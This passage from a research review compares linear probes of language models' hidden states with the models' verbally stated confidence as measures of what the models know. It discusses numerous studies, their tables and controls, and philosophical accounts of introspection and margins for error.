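Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe works much like Cho and colleagues' two-average reading, but it uses hidden states from the end of the question. It averages these states separately for questions the model went on to answer correctly and for the rest. A new question's score is its position along the line joining the two averages. The researchers used about 60,000 TriviaQA questions, 10,000 of them to choose a layer for each model, and then tested the probes on other subjects without retraining. They also asked each model to give, as a percentage, its confidence that it could answer the question. As a control, they trained a classifier on a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the six models.

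| Questions | Probe | Stated confidence | Question text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.50–0.91 | 0.34–0.53 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

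Excluding results on GSM8K, the probe beat stated confidence in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, on simple sums, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the probe had 0.835. For several smaller models, stated confidence had an AUROC of almost exactly 0.5, the same as if a model stated the same percentage every time.

On TriviaQA, the text classifier outperformed the probe for five of the six models, although it had no access to their hidden states. Much of a probe's success on familiar material could therefore come from recognising hard questions. On most other subjects, the probe clearly outperformed the text classifier, which is stronger evidence that the hidden state contains information about the model's own ability.

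However, a probe could rank well and still put the boundary in the wrong place. The researchers also turned the scores into verdicts, using a cut-off they had set on TriviaQA. On the city questions, the probe for Ministral 8B had an AUROC of 0.840, but its verdicts had an accuracy of only 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a probe trained on city questions. For Qwen2.5 7B, the accuracies were 0.515 and 0.762. In the two-stage model, this would be a large bias that appears when the subject changes. A probe can have less noise than a verbal self-report and still have a larger margin on one side of the boundary, until someone recalibrates it with labelled examples from the new subject.

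The probes trained on trivia failed on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with accuracies of about 0.50. The models themselves solved only 11 to 44 per cent of the problems. Probes trained on GSM8K had accuracies of 0.65 to 0.67, so the hidden states do contain some information about which problems a model will solve. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that correctness in arithmetic reasoning has a different direction in the hidden states from correctness about facts.

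Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt called for a specific answer. These questions had lower probe scores than the ones the models tried and got wrong. This could reflect a second margin, where models admit ignorance only far below the probe's boundary and give wrong answers in between. But the prompt also discouraged admitting ignorance, so models would tend to do it on the questions they were least able to answer. And because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they fitted the probe, it may have learned to detect these cases in particular.

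The experiment can't show whether stated confidence falls furthest behind the probe on questions the model only half knows. Each model answered each question once, without random sampling, so a question it would get right in five samples out of ten is recorded only as right or wrong. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose repeated sampling.

### A measure that needs no labelled answers

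Chen and colleagues tried to read a model's knowledge from its hidden states without training a probe. They ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately and instruct it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They compute P(Yes), the probability of "Yes" when those are the only two options. Like P(True), P(Yes) comes from querying the model, but it concerns the model's ability to answer rather than a particular answer.

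P(Yes) normally comes from the hidden state at the final layer and last token, which the model multiplies by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to earlier layers and tokens gives each of them a P(Yes) of its own. Chen and colleagues call the weighted average of these values Internal Confidence:

$$\text{IC} = \sum_{n}\sum_{l} w_n\, w_l\, P(\text{Yes} \mid \mathbf{h}_n^{(l)}), \qquad w \propto e^{-d^2}$$

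Here $n$ is the token, $l$ is the layer, and $d$ is the distance from the last token or the final layer. The formula puts about half the weight on the final layer at the last token and nearly all the rest on the three positions next to it. Internal Confidence therefore uses information from only slightly further back than the output does.

That was enough to help for two of the three models. The table gives the average AUROC on TriviaQA, SciQ and GSM8K, with greedy answers as the standard.

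| Model | P(Yes) | Internal Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.555 | 0.642 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.609 | 0.671 |

The method involved no training on labelled answers, so such training can't explain these gains, although the researchers did use validation questions to check how quickly the weights should fall off. One possible explanation is that the last steps before the output lose some information. On mathematics problems, the position that best separated the questions Llama could answer from the rest was at layer 27 of 32. But averaging could also explain the gains, because combining several noisy readings reduces noise even if no information is lost between them. The gains were also uneven, with Llama's AUROC rising from 0.554 to 0.687 on TriviaQA but not rising on SciQ.

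Internal Confidence is a weak measure compared with a trained probe. On TriviaQA, the probe that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained for Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.804, though the two studies used different prompts and graded answers differently. Chen and colleagues accepted an answer to a factual question if its wording overlapped sufficiently with the reference answer. This standard is looser than requiring an exact birth year, so it again changes which questions count as known. Their definition of knowledge, which they describe as a practical approximation, gives each question a single label, so their results don't show what happens on half-known questions either.

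### Right answers that a model never gives

A model may be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one even if the questions it can answer can be separated from those it can't. Gekhman and colleagues tested whether Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B could tell right answers from wrong ones, using about 1,700 questions for each model. The questions were about who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model and used another language model to mark them. In the 64 per cent of cases where the reference answer was missing from the samples, they added it.

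The researchers scored the answers with a linear probe and three measures based on the model's output: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). They left out verbal scores, which did very badly in early tests. The gap they report is therefore only between the probe and the output-based measures.

Gemma's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" show how the measure works. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine also called B58.

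| Answer | Correct | Probability of answer | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The probability of the answer puts three pairs in the correct order, P(True) puts five and the probe puts all eight, so $K$ is 0.375, 0.625 and 1 respectively.

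The probe had the highest average $K$ for every model and every type of question. Its $K$ was on average 40 per cent higher than that of the best output measure, ranging from 14 per cent higher for Llama to 57 per cent higher for Gemma. P(True) was always the best output measure, so these models were better at recognising right answers than at producing them.

A probe can reach a $K$ of 1 by a narrow margin. In the Volvo example, it scores "Volvo" at 0.080 and "BMW Group" at 0.065, and a small change in the hidden state could reverse that order. Williamson would not count this as knowledge if the reversal could easily have happened. *Inside-Out* defines $K$ as an average over different wordings of a question, which would test for such reversals, but the experiment used one wording because of the cost. $K$ also counts each distinct answer once, however often the model gives it. Suppose a model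 gives the right answer 2 per cent of the time, one wrong answer 89 per cent of the time and nine other wrong answers 1 per cent each. Ranked by output probability, the right answer comes above nine of the ten wrong ones, so $K$ is 0.9 even though the model answers wrongly 98 per cent of the time.

For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 per cent of all questions, the model never produced the reference answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when it was added to the candidates. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many candidates, and the questions about marriage had more than 200 distinct answers on average. Luck is more plausible for questions with only a handful of candidates, like the one about the Volvo.

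Whether these cases support a second margin depends on how we measure distance from the boundary. Measured by success rate, they are as far below it as possible, where an extra margin should matter little. But some may lie just above it if we measure how strongly the hidden state favours the right answer. The model would then need a stronger state to produce an answer than a probe needs to recognise it. That would be a second margin for giving answers, but it would not by itself show one for verbal self-reports. Testing this would require knowing how far the right answer led in the probe's ranking.

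The hidden knowledge was hard to use. Choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for greedy decoding and 22.0 per cent for choosing the most common answer. When the researchers added the reference answers that were missing from the samples, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0 per cent, so the main obstacle was that the models hadn't generated the right answers.

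Gekhman and colleagues do not break down the gap between the probe and P(True) by the share of sampled answers that are right. With 1,000 graded samples per question, they could estimate that share far more precisely than ten or thirty samples allow. About 44 per cent of the questions had at least one right answer among their samples, so there should be enough questions with both right and wrong answers to compare the two methods where about half the samples are right.

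### Self-knowledge in a model's choices

Language models learn from text in which people describe what they know, so a plausible self-report may only imitate that text. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) infers self-knowledge from what models choose to do rather than from their self-reports.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then either answers each new question itself or passes it to the teammate, aiming for the highest team score. The questions are hard, cover science and obscure facts, and come in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. Because each model had already answered them in an ordinary test, Ackerman could check whether it tended to pass the teammate the ones it had got wrong. The analysis controlled for clues that anyone could use, such as a question's topic and length. For some models, it also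 controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

Many of the 17 models delegated such questions more often than those clues would explain, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3. For a model that is right half the time and delegates half the time, an ordinary correlation of 0.3 would mean delegating 65 per cent of the questions it gets wrong and 35 per cent of those it gets right. The decisions to delegate followed the models' uncertainty somewhat better, with a correlation of up to nearly 0.5 on multiple-choice questions, where uncertainty was measured by how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with its teammate than the stronger of the two would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the four question sets.

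Poor self-knowledge is only one possible reason for such low correlations. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate even to a very accurate teammate. When models answered instead of delegating, nearly 30 per cent of their answers differed from those in the earlier test. A model that correctly judged its chances in the game would still seem wrong if the new prompt had changed its answer. The models date from February 2024 to August 2025, and the newer ones generally did better, so current models may score higher.

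The changed answers probably come mostly from questions the model half knows, because a small change in the prompt is unlikely to change an answer that the model gives with a probability of 0.99. If so, delegation should match the earlier test least well on those questions. But Ackerman gives an overall correlation for each question set, not the rate of delegation at each level of uncertainty. Leaving out the changed answers reduced the newer models' lead but did not remove it.

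A second experiment, the Second Chance Game, tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model is given a question from the earlier test and told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, without being shown that answer. It succeeds if it gives a different one. For comparison, Ackerman used a neutral prompt stating that the first response had been lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often than under the neutral prompt, but the increase was at most about half of what perfect self-prediction would produce. Random guessing, a preference for implausible options, or extra noise could not explain the result for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

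There is some evidence about uncertain items here, and it does not fit a second margin. The models were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it, so they failed most often on answers they had been confident in. But unsure answers also change more often by chance, and it is unclear how much of the pattern remains after allowing for that. The target is also different, because a model can predict which answer it will give without knowing whether that answer is right.

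### Grammatical judgements and a model's own probabilities

Researchers can check a model's reports about grammar directly against the state they are supposed to describe, because the probabilities a model gives two sentences show which it prefers. Most of these experiments don't allow such a check. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, used 1,048 pairs of sentences in which a small difference makes one grammatical and the other not. For 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, they computed the difference between the log-probabilities of the sentences in each pair. They also asked the models, in eight wordings, which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable, and recorded the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". Both methods query the model, and the prompts ask about the sentences rather than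 the model itself.

Comparing probabilities and asking the model a question both identified the grammatical sentence well above chance. The first method did better for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, and the second did better for larger ones. Within a model, however, the correlation between the two methods never exceeded 0.25 on the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed. The correlation is low partly because the researchers had dropped the easy pairs, on which almost any two methods would agree.

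If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should match those probabilities better than another model's. Song and colleagues tested this on a set of models that included versions of the same model differing only in their random starting point. After controlling for how similar each pair of models was, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which the models chose the better next word in real and in meaningless text, gave the same result.

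Comparing near-identical models is not a very sensitive test. Suppose a model's answers correlate at 0.25 with its own probabilities, which correlate at 0.95 with its twin's. If the answers depend only on the model's own probabilities, they should correlate at about 0.24 with the twin's, a difference too small to detect reliably. Comparing less similar models is more informative, because a model's own probabilities should then predict its answers much better than the other model's do. Song and colleagues still found no advantage beyond what similarity would predict. The answers therefore seem to come from knowledge about grammar that the models share, rather than from noisy readings of each model's own probabilities. This would explain how the larger models could answer more accurately than their own probabilities would suggest.

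The counterpart of a half-known question would be a pair of sentences to which a model gives nearly equal probabilities. The 294 contested pairs don't quite fit this description, because models can disagree about a pair even when each has a strong preference. Song and colleagues measured the strength of every preference but did not report agreement separately for weak and strong preferences. If there were a second margin for error, the two methods would disagree mainly on pairs where the model's preference is weak. Frequent disagreement on pairs where it is strong would be further evidence that the answers have a different source.

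## Whether the advantage lies in the hidden state or in the probe's training

In most comparisons of probes with verbal self-reports, the researcher trains the probe on thousands of answers marked right or wrong but only prompts the model. A probe's lead may therefore come from the marked answers instead of the hidden state. It could also come from surface features of the text, from the probe and the report having different targets, or from test questions that resemble the training questions. None of these would mean that readings of the hidden state stay reliable closer to the boundary than verbal reports do.

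### Training the report as well

Probes need no separate calibration because they are already trained on correctness labels, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* notes. Models usually get far less help with their verbal reports. Ghosh and colleagues observe that most benchmarks ask for the model's confidence with a single prompt template. A fairer test also trains the model to state its confidence, using questions like those used to train the probe.

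Xi and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B's confidence reports on three different targets, always with training questions from TriviaQA. One target was whether the model's answers were right or wrong, for which they used the method from *ConfTuner* (2025). For the other two, they replaced the confidences in the model's answers with either probe scores or the model's success rate on each question over repeated samples.

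| Reading for Qwen3-14B | Training target | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | None | 0.825 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence | Success rate | 0.878 | 0.747 |
| Stated confidence (ConfTuner) | Right or wrong | 0.913 | 0.815 |
| Stated confidence | Probe score | 0.930 | 0.785 |
| Probe | Right or wrong | 0.948 | 0.814 |

On TriviaQA, the untrained report is 0.123 behind the probe. ConfTuner, which uses the same kind of label as the probe, closes 72 per cent of that gap, and it closes the whole gap on the other three sets. Most of the probe's lead in this study therefore comes from its training, although the ConfTuner figures are from a single run. Practice in stating a number does not explain the improvement, because when the researchers fine-tuned the model without changing the confidences, the AUROC on TriviaQA fell slightly to 0.814.

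Label accuracy is not the whole explanation. On multiple-choice questions, the sampled success rates were typically within 0.07 of the true rates, while the probe scores were off by 0.26. Yet the report trained on success rates had an AUROC of 0.783 on MMLU, compared with 0.856 for the one trained on probe scores, which is the reverse of what we would expect if only label accuracy mattered. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's scores reflect what the hidden state encodes, which the model can learn to reproduce for new questions. Success rates also vary for reasons that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise that part.

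They tested this with mixed targets on the factual questions. Targets that ranked the questions as the probe did, but used the success-rate values, lowered the ECE on the three other sets from 0.23 to 0.145. Targets that ranked the questions by success rate, but used the probe's values, did not lower it. But 92 per cent of the improvement in the Brier score came from questions that the model answered correctly less than 5 per cent of the time, so the information in the hidden state helped mainly with questions far below the boundary, where a second margin should hardly matter.

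*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (Cacioli, 2026) extends this kind of training to eight models from four families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Before training, the models' average stated confidence was about 95 to 99 per cent. Probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the eight models. Cacioli fine-tuned each model with the probe's scores as targets, using LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, the trained reports achieved 91 to 115 per cent of the probe's discrimination.

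The results at 70 billion parameters are weaker. After two stages of training, the AUROC was 0.797, which closed 66 per cent of the gap to the probe. Cacioli obtained this figure by querying the probabilities of the possible confidence tokens rather than using the number the model stated, so it does not show that a model of this size can put the probe's information into words.

Cacioli interprets the original failure as one of routing, in which the model has information about correctness that does not reach the position where it states its confidence. Swapping hidden states at that position could raise or lower the stated confidence, but swapping them in the middle of the question did not have this effect. This interpretation seems to conflict with the evidence from Gemma and Qwen2.5-7B that a report's errors are mostly in place before the model starts to word it. Both can be true, because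 the state at the final position may already contain a poor estimate while better information remains at earlier positions.

Fine-tuning might also create a new ability. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence against this. Stated confidence was already related to the model's uncertainty about its answers before fine-tuning, and afterwards the hidden states behind the reports contained more information about that uncertainty. Still, fine-tuning can adjust many more parameters than a linear probe has. The comparison now favours the report, and a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model might outperform the report again.

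An easier way to make the comparison fairer is to recalibrate the model's outputs on labelled answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) did this for six confidence signals using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to each. The linear probe then had a Brier score of 0.184, and the best output signal had 0.187. A probe made from a small neural network did worse than that output signal, scoring 0.196.

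### What a probe can learn from the text

A probe with thousands of weights can find patterns in almost any set of labels. *Not One Belief* warns that such a probe can learn the task itself without revealing what the hidden state encodes. Control tasks measure how much this happens. The researcher removes the signal the probe is supposed to detect, trains the same kind of probe again, and checks how well it still performs.

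In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) used several such controls in a study of numerical questions about company filings. The main set, FinQA, has about 6,100 usable questions, such as how much a company's revenue grew between two years. Wang trained probes on three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to predict whether an answer was correct from the hidden states averaged over all its tokens. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.786.

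When Wang shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, as expected by chance. When Wang took the hidden states from a copy of Qwen3-8B with random weights, the AUROC was still 0.625. A random network has learned nothing about finance, but different words still produce different hidden states in it, so a probe can pick up properties of the text that correlate with mistakes. A third control used layer 0, where each token has its initial vector and the network has not yet combined information from different tokens. The AUROC there was 0.62 to 0.67.

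The floor for this task is therefore about 0.63. The probe beats it by 0.161, a little over half of its apparent lead of 0.286 over 0.5. This is a rough estimate because Wang ran the random-weights control on a pilot set of 800 questions.

Text-only baselines, which are classifiers trained without hidden states, address the same worry. Ghosh and colleagues matched many early-layer probes with a baseline that used word counts. Xi and colleagues trained a slightly richer one on four features visible from outside the model: reasoning length, number of hesitations, stated confidence and token probability. On TriviaQA it had an AUROC of 0.858, better than stated confidence alone but well below the probe. On the three other sets it scored 0.697, slightly worse than stated confidence and much worse than the probe's 0.814. This suggests that the surface patterns were specific to TriviaQA and that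 much of what the probe used carried over to the other sets.

An overconfident verbal report is still a failure when a text-only baseline does as well as a probe. The model has processed the same text, so if an obscure name is enough to predict a wrong answer, a stated confidence of 95 makes poor use of the available evidence. But we can't then infer anything about the internal state's margin for error from the probe's success, because someone could make the same prediction without examining the model.

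### A probe for a different quantity

A probe can detect something almost perfectly and still be useless for predicting whether an answer is right. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps and secretly replaced an intermediate result with a wrong one. Some wrong results were too large by 1, some were ten times too large, and others had the wrong unit or came from the wrong operation. Four small Qwen and Llama models then continued from the corrupted step, one of them both with and without extended reasoning.

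A linear probe separated corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every case. But when the researchers tested whether the same probe could predict which corrupted problems the model would get wrong despite solving the clean version, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. The models' stated confidence took two extreme values, and answers with the high value were wrong about as often as answers with the low one.

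Goel and colleagues describe this as knowing without saying, but the probe indicates whether an earlier step is corrupted, while the report concerns confidence in an answer. Unless the models also report whether the earlier step contains a mistake, the experiment cannot show that they fail to put the detected information into words.

The experiment also does not show that the hidden state lacks information about failure. The researchers trained the probe to detect corruption, and it gives nearly all corrupted problems a high score, so its scores provide little basis for ranking them. A probe trained on failures might do better. The figures near 0.5 are probably also imprecise. In the models that answered directly, corruption lowered accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, so there may have been few failures to predict.

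The probe may not even be detecting a mistake in the reasoning. Goel and colleagues infer that the signal comes from the model's computation because a probe on the last token has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at layer 0. But if the last token is the same in every prompt, its initial vector is also the same, so a probe there could not do better. When the researchers averaged layer 0 over all tokens, the AUROC was already about 0.91. That average mostly records which tokens occur in the prompt, much like a word count. One layer may be enough to carry such an average to the last token, which could explain the sharp rise between layers 0 and 1 that the researchers found puzzling.

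They did run two good controls. In the first, they kept all versions of each problem together in either the training or the test set, which changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. In the second, a probe trained on four kinds of error detected the fifth with an AUROC above 0.91, so it had not just learned features specific to each kind. They ran this second test at each model's best layer. Running it at layer 0 would show whether counting tokens generalises equally well.

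An attempt to repair the answers provides further evidence that the probe detects something other than the cause of failure. When the probe signalled an error, the researchers had the model redo the suspect step. This reduced the share of problems that triggered the probe from nearly all to about a third, but the answers hardly improved. On 65 corrupted problems, Qwen2.5-3B went from wrong to right in 21 cases and from right to wrong in 16.

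Probes trained to detect correctness can also end up measuring something else. *Not One Belief* fitted a probe to a model's first answer and kept the probe fixed while a user replied and the conversation continued. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer the model kept. The probe may therefore partly measure the model's commitment to an answer, which stated confidence also seems to express.

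### New subjects and languages

Even a probe that detects the right quantity may do so only on questions like those in its training set. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) tested this by training a probe on a model's answers to French questions and applying it, without retraining, to the same questions in other languages. The table compares this probe with probes trained on each language, using Qwen3 8B on MKQA, a set of short factual questions.

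| Language | AUROC, French probe | AUROC, own-language probe | ECE, French probe | ECE, own-language probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Spanish | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Polish | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| English | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

The French probe ranked Spanish answers just as well as French ones, but did worse on less closely related languages. Kyriakou and colleagues report that this pattern held fairly consistently and that the probe still outperformed several other ways of estimating confidence. Some information about correctness therefore seems to be shared across the languages rather than tied to particular words, which also counts against the worry about surface features.

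Calibration carried over less consistently. In Spanish the AUROC did not fall, but the ECE rose from 0.12 to 0.20. In Polish the probe's ECE was 0.24. The model answered only 16 per cent of the Polish questions correctly, so giving every answer a score of zero would have produced a lower ECE, 0.16. This miscalibration is mostly a bias, like the one Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probes showed on new subjects, and labelled examples in the new language could correct it. When Xi and colleagues moved a probe from trivia to the mathematics problems of MATH-500, its ranking was also still useful but its probabilities were not.

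Wang's probes failed more seriously. FinQA and a second dataset, TAT-QA, both contain numerical questions about company filings, but TAT-QA's are shorter and more often require finding a figure than calculating one. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC in all three models, a loss that recalibration cannot repair. They usually did worse than signals from the model's own output.

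Verbal self-reports can also get worse on new questions, even without training on the old ones. Between TriviaQA and Xi and colleagues' three other sets, AUROC fell by 0.110 for Qwen3-14B's untrained stated confidence and by 0.134 for the probe, though the probe's remained higher. Trained self-reports can also work on new questions. Cacioli's had AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834 on two new sets of factual questions, and *Rewarding Doubt* (2026), which trains stated confidence by reinforcement learning, reports better calibration on tasks not used in training.

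A probe's readings are hard to count as knowledge because its margin for error holds only for a particular kind of question. Suppose a probe is reliable on FinQA questions and unreliable on TAT-QA questions, and the user can't tell which kind a question is. A correct reading on a FinQA question is then partly luck, because the user would have trusted the same score on a TAT-QA question.

### Confident errors and borderline answers

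If probes outperform self-reports because they have a smaller margin for error, their advantage should be largest near the boundary. Wang's study comes closer than most to testing this. For each question, Wang compared the model's main answer with eight further samples and counted it as confident if all eight agreed with it and as unsure otherwise. Borderline questions should fall in the unsure group because they produce mixed answers.

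Wang also trained the main baseline on the same labels as the probe. This baseline was a classifier that combined P(True) with three measures of token probability. The table compares it with the probe on FinQA.

| AUROC on FinQA | Combined outputs, confident | Probe, confident | Combined outputs, unsure | Probe, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.646 | 0.766 | 0.655 | 0.722 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.540 | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.730 |
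| Gemma 2 9B | 0.646 | 0.755 | 0.692 | 0.715 |

The probe leads by 0.11 to 0.16 among confident answers. Among unsure answers, it leads by 0.07 for Qwen and by about 0.02 for the other two models, where the lead could be due to chance. On the unsure answers in TAT-QA, the combined outputs did better than the probe for all three models. If the probe had a smaller margin for error, we would expect the opposite pattern, with its largest lead among unsure answers. The probe does best on errors that the model repeats in every sample, which lie far from the boundary on the wrong side.

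Part of the contrast follows from how Wang formed the groups. Answers on which all samples agree tend to have similar, high output probabilities, so those probabilities can hardly separate them. The probe's scores are only loosely related to agreement, so selecting answers by agreement weakens them less. The unsure group is also broad, ranging from answers that match seven of the eight samples to answers that match none. A finer division might still reveal a lead close to the boundary, but the published groups show little sign of one.

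Wang asked more broadly whether hidden states carry information that a model's observable output does not. On FinQA, they carry information that measures of confidence miss. After Wang removed everything that the confidence measures could explain linearly, the probe's scores still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38. The probe was especially good at spotting answers with the wrong sign and answers in which the model had found the right figures but calculated wrongly. Someone who could check only a fifth of Qwen's answers would catch 45 per cent of all errors by using the probe to choose which ones, compared with 38 per cent by using the combined outputs.

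However, the written reasoning is also observable, and Wang did not train a classifier on it. A wrong operation is visible in the text, so a second model that checked the working might find the same errors. Flaws in the written reasoning cannot explain the result of a probe applied before the model wrote anything, which had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73 on the confident answers. That probe may partly recognise difficult questions. Wang also did not ask the models to state their confidence, so the study compares a probe with queries and does not test verbal self-reports.

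### Whose margin a probe measures

Williamson's argument concerns one subject, who knows something and may not know that they know it. A researcher using a probe is a second subject, who stands to the model's hidden state roughly as Mr Magoo stands to the tree. The probe's margin is the researcher's margin for knowing about the model. It does not show how close to the boundary the model's state could be while the model still knew what state it was in.

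Whether a verbal self-report shows this depends on how the model arrives at it. Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of someone who can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, as other people would have to. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comşa and Shanahan, 2025) proposes a less demanding standard for language models, under which a model introspects if it describes an internal state correctly and that state helped cause the description.

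Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have learned the same thing. They propose a stricter definition, under which introspection must give a system information about its internal states more reliably than a third party without special knowledge of the situation could get it with the same amount of computation or less.

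Four GPT and Gemini models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature, an internal setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is, was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when asked for a crazy sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting was. They judged their own temperature no better than they judged another model's from its text. Their reports came from the style of the sentence, which any reader can see.

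This definition is harder to apply to a comparison with probes. Once trained, a linear probe needs very little computation. In Wang's study it added one multiplication of two vectors per answer, while a verbal self-report requires the model to process another prompt and write a reply. If outsiders may use such a probe, a report that is less reliable than the probe is not introspection. But the probe also needs access to the hidden states and, in Xi and colleagues' case, 10,000 training questions. Song, Lederman and colleagues would count a report as introspective if a third party could match it only with a computationally intensive probe. They do not say whether training counts toward that computation, or whether access to hidden states counts as special knowledge. If either does, a report can be introspective and still have a larger margin for error than a probe.

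A report may also rest on surface cues even when the task seems to require access to hidden states. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which researchers label sentences according to a model's hidden states, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label a new sentence. Simple classifiers that used only the input, with no access to the later hidden states, did as well as the model, so success on this task need not reflect self-monitoring. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that the meaning of the sentences no longer predicted them, the models performed closer to chance.

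They also tested whether models can detect tampering with their own hidden states. Three open models could not reliably distinguish such tampering from strange material in the prompt. Earlier successes may therefore show only that models can detect something unusual, not that they can identify its source.

Singh and colleagues require, for privileged access, that the labels share little information with the text and much with the hidden states. No ordinary run can literally meet this requirement. With fixed weights, the text determines the hidden states, so by the data-processing inequality the hidden states cannot contain more information about a label than the text does. The requirement makes sense if it concerns what someone can extract from the text with limited effort, which makes it similar to Song, Lederman and colleagues' condition about effort. The same qualification applies to every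 claim that a probe finds something beyond the text.

Singh and colleagues argue that even privileged access is not enough for introspection. All of a model's computation uses its hidden states, including tasks that nobody would call introspection, such as labelling a film review as positive. Introspection in their strong sense requires a second process that represents the one producing the answer and can fail separately from it, for example by assigning low confidence to a correct answer. Only a report from such a process would have a second margin for error in Williamson's sense. A report inferred from the wording of the question can also be inaccurate near the boundary, but it errs as an outside observer would, working from worse evidence than the probe's.

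When Miao and Ungar steered a model's stated confidence to match a probe, the probe supplied the estimate. The models that Xi and colleagues and Cacioli fine-tuned on probe scores no longer need the probe when they report, so the estimate comes from their own computation. It may still not depend on privileged access, and a second model could help to settle whether it does. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) proposes testing this in its own experiments by training a different model to predict the first one's responses. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour. Singh and colleagues reply that the model may have succeeded by working out its answer again, as in Das and Salow's rule, without monitoring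 anything.

For stated confidence, the researcher would train a second model on the first model's questions, answers and probe scores, and compare the two models at each distance from the boundary. If the second model did equally well, the first model's reports could have as small a margin as the probe without being evidence of self-knowledge.
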